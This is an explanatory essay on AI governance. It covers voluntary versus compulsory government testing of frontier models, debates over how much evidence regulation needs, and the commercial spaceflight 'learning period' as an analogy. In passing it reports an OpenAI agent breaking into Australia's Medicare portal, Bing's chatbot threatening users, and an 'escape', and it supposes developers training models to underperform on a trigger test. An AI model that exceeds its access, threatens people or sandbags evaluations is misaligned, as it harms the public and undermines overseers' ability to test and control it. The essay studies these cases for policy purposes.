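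Taylor (2026), who set up the American centre and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that safety benchmarks should be public and easy to interpret. Public benchmarks would let anyone repeat a test, but they can overstate a model's abilities. In the DeepSeek evaluation, the model looked better on familiar tests than on private ones. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, the scores and their uncertainty, and keep some of the questions secret. CAISI did roughly this with PortBench. Officials could also delay a report until the developer has fixed the weaknesses it describes.

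### Voluntary or compulsory testing?

The British government argued in February 2024 that binding rules introduced too early might miss the real risks, become outdated and hold back innovation. Labour won that year's election after promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but it has not yet introduced a bill. In December 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that agreement on international principles should come first. Britain also has limited leverage, because most of the companies it wants to test are American and could release a model elsewhere first.

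The Trump administration's reasons are more ideological. The order's opening section attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Officials also want developers as partners in defending government networks, and a compulsory scheme might damage that relationship.

Voluntary testing has worked better than its critics might have expected. Companies have given the British institute unreleased models, versions without safeguards and details of their defences, although no law required it. If they were ordered to provide access, they might hand over only what the order specified and bring lawyers to every meeting. The European Union can compel access but has not publicly done so, and its regulator does not yet have the staff it needs. So far it has found out less than the British institute, which has skilled staff but no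 legal powers.

When testing is voluntary, the companies most willing to take part may not be the ones whose models most need testing. Voluntary testing also depends on companies' goodwill, which governments can lose. After the export controls on Mythos and Fable, a developer might reasonably worry that showing officials a powerful model will lead them to restrict it. Another might take part because it fears what would happen if it refused, and then the testing is not really voluntary. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects companies' willingness to comply.

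A law could set minimum requirements and leave the rest to agreement. For example, it could require every developer of a frontier model to give the institute a version without safeguards for a fixed period, and protect the institute's right to publish a summary. This would still be a process rule if companies could release their models whatever the result. The institute would need a bigger budget, though, and American lawmakers have been slow to provide one. A House bill would write CAISI's role into law but raise its funding only to $20 million, because a procedural rule stopped members from authorising more. Another draft would authorise $100 million and have the centre license private auditors, whose recommendations companies could ignore.

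When officials get access to a model may matter as much as whether that access is compulsory. The American scheme begins shortly before a developer shares a model with outsiders, but some models do damage earlier. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was experimental, and the company was using it internally. To catch a case like that, officials would have to test models before a company's own staff use them, and neither Britain nor the United States requires this.

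## When does gathering evidence become a way to avoid regulating?

A company that dislikes a proposed rule can always ask the government to gather more evidence first. The request may be sensible, since officials who act on a guess can do harm, but it may also be a way to delay the rule indefinitely. AI researchers have argued about how to tell the two apart since 2024, when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first frontier AI bill, and said AI rules should rest on empirical evidence.

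### How much evidence is enough?

Days before the veto, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, argued that lawmakers need strong evidence of a risk before they adopt "highly committal policy". They did not define the phrase, but it presumably covers bans, licences and other rules that are expensive to follow and hard to undo. They reasoned that a major law written without a clear understanding of the danger may do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner only information available in any library, restricting the chatbot achieves little.

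Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to delay substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they argue that a government that demands strong evidence before adopting any rule will also delay the process rules that could supply that evidence. They think ignorance is a reason to adopt process rules at once.

They also argue that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers tend to study openly offensive statements more than subtle bias, because they are easier to measure. A good safety record can also come just before a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

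Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with the campaigns that delayed rules on tobacco and fossil fuels. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to think that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". They also point out that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had ties to AI businesses that it did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the article critically, but they do not refute it. The tobacco comparison is also limited, because by the mid-1960s researchers had strong evidence that smoking killed people, while the catastrophes SB 1047 was meant to prevent had not happened.

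The two sides were closer than this exchange suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also favoured more transparency and reporting of harm after release, and thought a registry of capable models might help. But they wanted more rigorous study of which models to cover, because they saw no solid evidence for the compute thresholds then in use. In the 2025 California report, Bommasani and colleagues counted forecasts, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as past harms. They also recommended policies that would generate more evidence, and SB 53 followed that advice.

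By 2025, both sides supported most kinds of process rule but still disagreed about how much proof a substantive rule needs. Neither had shown how to stop a government from collecting information indefinitely without deciding anything.

### Fifteen ways to produce evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for governments that want better evidence about AI. All are process rules or institutions that governments can adopt before they know which risks will be serious.

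The list begins with a government institute that studies risks and tests models. The next nine goals concern documentation. Developers would register their most capable models, describe each model's purpose and scale, assess its risks, and have an independent party do the same. They would also document their plans for reducing risks, their monitoring after release, their security, their computing power and their procedures for shutting a model down.

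Two further goals are meant to make companies take this paperwork seriously. Regulators would see the full documents and the public would see redacted ones, and courts could compare a company's documents with its competitors'. A company sued over an accident might then have to explain why it skipped a test that its rivals ran. Casper and colleagues think compulsory documents matter because lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, since an opponent could use the record in court. The last three goals are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports.

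In February 2025 Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions against the list. The European Union met nine goals in full and five in part. China and South Korea each met three in full and several more in part. Britain, Canada and the United States had set up institutes but had put none of the other goals into force, and Brazil had only proposals. No jurisdiction let courts compare companies' documents.

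Since then, the American states have changed the picture most.

| Goal | United States, February 2025 | United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registering models and reporting compute | Proposed in part | No federal rule followed |
| Internal risk assessments | No | California requires summaries |
| Independent risk assessments | No | Illinois has passed a law requiring audits |
| Plans to reduce risks | No | Required in California, and in New York from January 2027 |
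| Whistleblower protection | No | California protects warnings of catastrophic danger |
| Incident reports | No | Required in California, with a narrow definition, and in New York from January 2027 |
| Comparing documents in court | No | No |

A list like this shows which laws exist but not what officials have learned from them. Britain meets far fewer of the goals than the European Union, yet its institute has learned more.

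### The learning period for commercial spaceflight

Commercial human spaceflight is a good test of both views because the US Congress banned most safety rules for passengers so that the industry could learn first. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses private launches and makes rules to protect people on the ground. In 2004 Congress also gave it authority over the safety of people on board, but barred it from using most of that authority for eight years. The agency could act only against a design or practice that had caused, or nearly caused, a serious or fatal injury. Companies had to warn passengers in writing about the risks and tell them that the government had not certified the vehicle.

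Congress called this a "learning period". For *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, an independent review that Congress had ordered, Ligor, Miller and colleagues (2023) asked people involved in drafting a later extension what it was for. Those people said that companies needed time to try different designs and develop their own standards, and that early rules might have restricted them.

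The ban was meant to last eight years, until 2012, but Congress extended it because there had been too few flights to learn from, according to SpaceNews (2023). Congress later extended it to 2023 and then, through several shorter extensions, to January 2025. It now runs until January 2028, according to the FAA's *Human Space Flight* page, and will have lasted 23 years by then.

The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) counts 51 licensed or permitted missions by May 2025, more than half of them since 2021. No passenger had died, but a crew member was killed in 2014 when Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke apart on a test flight. That was one disaster in 36 suborbital flights, a rate of about 2.8%.

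Officials could never have learned enough from accident counts alone. NASA, for example, requires companies that carry its astronauts to show that the estimated risk of losing the crew is no more than 1 in 270. To demonstrate that from flight records with 95% confidence, a company would need about 800 flights in a row without losing a crew. Officials needed information about near misses, failed parts and ground tests, which only the companies had.

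#### What officials learned

Companies had no duty to share that information for the sake of passenger safety, and they mostly kept it to themselves. Ligor and colleagues could not assess companies' safety practices because the companies treated them as proprietary. When they asked for the forms that warn passengers of the risks, nobody would provide one. The FAA's 2023 *Report to Congress* found that the industry had no interest in a voluntary safety reporting system. Companies feared that reporting a problem could put off investors or let rivals learn for free from an expensive mistake. They also lacked the legal protection that airlines get for safety data they volunteer.

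The same industry shared plenty of information when rules required it. One industry group told Ligor and colleagues that it had sent the agency about 13,000 pages to meet existing rules, which mainly protect the public on the ground.

Officials also had no clear test for when the industry was ready for a safety framework. In 2015 Congress asked for measures of readiness. The FAA's list included the extent to which people were flying for adventure and how much evidence there was of unsafe operations, but it set no target for either. The FAA later acknowledged that the indicators had no specific, measurable metrics. In 2023 it reviewed them and concluded that the industry was ready. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency's industry advisory committee was sceptical and said the industry would be ready only when flights were routine and frequent, which "could take decades".

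The deadlines had little force because nothing had to happen when they arrived. The FAA's advisory committee noted that the end of the ban would have allowed new rules but not required them. The agency expected to need about five years to write a rule. Ligor and colleagues recommended letting the ban expire, but Congress extended it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress did not ask for new reports in the latest extension. The 2014 death also allowed the agency to regulate, but it issued no rule, and the accident investigators had not recommended one.

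#### What the case says about the dispute

The case gives some support to Bommasani and colleagues. Only three American companies fly people to space, and their vehicles are very different. Detailed design rules written in 2004 would have covered vehicles that mostly did not exist. A government official told Ligor and colleagues the same thing about writing rules for companies still designing their vehicles.

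This case supports Casper and colleagues more strongly on process rules, because delay by itself produced little evidence. Ligor and colleagues suggested that Congress could keep the ban but let the agency make rules about collecting and sharing safety data. If Congress had done this from the start, officials might not have learned much in the early years, when almost nobody was flying, but they would have had records from the much busier period after 2018.

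Supporters can still defend the learning period as a choice to let informed adults take risks. That defence is weaker for AI, because the people a model harms may never have agreed to use it. In May 2025 the House nonetheless passed a bill with a similar pause for AI, a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The ban would not have required companies to tell the government anything in the meantime. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

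### Do information duties lead to heavier rules?

Companies often resist process rules because they expect heavier ones to follow, as happened with some registries. California agencies also proposed minimum safety standards less than a year after SB 53 took effect. Some supporters of such laws openly favor further regulation. Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" in American AI regulation.

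Casper and colleagues agree that regulation can gradually expand. But they argue that a reporting requirement leads to a heavier rule only if the reports persuade elected lawmakers, and that a democratic society should not need protection from information about the products it uses.

This is a good answer to people who would prefer that the government not know, but it assumes that new rules follow from what the reports contain. California, for example, began revising SB 53 in response to news stories. With a reporting scheme, a government also gains staff, legal definitions and a list of companies, which make the next rule easier to adopt regardless of what the reports contain.

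The information may also be one-sided. Incident reports describe harm and seldom mention benefits, so lawmakers who rely on them may overestimate the danger. Casper and colleagues object to existing evidence because it favours the industry, but evidence from compulsory reports can be biased against it. Fear of heavier rules also encourages companies to answer as narrowly as the law allows.

Information sometimes leads to lighter rules, as it did for recombinant DNA research. Lawmakers could make this more likely by requiring an agency to consider loosening a rule whenever it considers tightening one. They could also limit how officials use the reports companies submit, as the law does for American energy surveys. But companies have reason to doubt that these protections will last, since a later legislature can repeal them.

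### Sunsets, triggers and reviews

Lawmakers have several ways to keep a period of study from going on forever.

A **sunset clause** ends a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. If a reporting duty has one, its supporters must eventually show that the reports were useful, which should reassure companies that fear regulatory creep. The U.S. ban on regulating passenger safety in commercial spaceflight has a sunset too, but Congress has renewed the ban repeatedly. A sunset on a ban would work better if a basic rule automatically replaced the ban when it ended. Companies would then have a reason to supply evidence for a better rule before the deadline, much as chemical users pooled their expertise once the Montreal Protocol committed them to cuts.

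A **trigger** commits the government in advance to a response if a specified event occurs. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint of this kind that would match possible developments, such as a new capability or a proven harm, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether AI will make large cyberattacks common might still agree on what to do if it does. The spaceflight law's exception for serious injuries was a weak trigger because it permitted a response but didn't require one.

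Suppose a law said that if a model completed a specified simulated attack in at least 10 of 20 attempts, its developer would have 60 days to meet a higher standard for protecting the weights. Everyone would know the condition and the consequence beforehand, but chance would affect the result. A model that succeeds 40% of the time would still trigger the rule in about a quarter of such tests, and one that succeeds 50% of the time would not trigger it in about 41%. More attempts would reduce both errors. A developer might also train its model to do badly on that particular test. And a trigger covers only dangers that people have foreseen. Probably nobody would have written one for an AI agent that breaks into a Medicare statistics portal while researching skin medicines.

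A **mandatory review** requires officials to report by a set date on whether a law needs changing. Reviews are the most common of these designs in AI law. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's main definitions. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to review parts of the Act every year and to report on the whole Act by August 2029, then every four years. But a review achieves little if lawmakers can ignore it, as Congress ignored the spaceflight reports.

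AI laws also contain triggers, mostly for process rules. In California and the EU, developers automatically take on new duties when a model passes a compute threshold. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, but it is not required to. Neither California's law nor the EU's appears to impose substantive restrictions automatically when a test finds a danger, or to expire as a whole on a set date.

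### When evidence expires

The boiler research was still correct when Congress used it sixteen years later, but AI research seldom stays correct that long. An agency finishing a five-year rulemaking on AI now would have started it in December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A careful study in early 2025 could have concluded that models were poor hackers, and the British institute's results would have contradicted it a year later, before most agencies could propose a rule.

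Officials who want strong evidence before acting need findings that remain useful after a model is replaced, such as how fast hacking ability is improving, how often safeguards fail, and whether companies keep their published promises. Process rules can also produce evidence too slowly. California, for example, began revising SB 53 before the law's first annual incident report was due.

Rapid change also strengthens the case against detailed substantive rules, since a rule written for this year's models may not suit next year's. A legislature can instead set a goal and let an agency adjust the technical details, as the National Institutes of Health did with its genetic research guidelines. That gives more power to unelected officials, who may become too close to the industry. The legislature also has to grant the power clearly, or the agency may lose in court, as the Food and Drug Administration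 did when it tried to regulate tobacco.

Lawmakers could also ask for less evidence when a rule is easier to undo, which would give the phrase "highly committal" a practical meaning. One well-documented escape might justify ordering a company to suspend a type of internal test for two weeks. A permanent licensing system would need much stronger evidence, because companies would build their businesses around it and an agency would come to depend on it.
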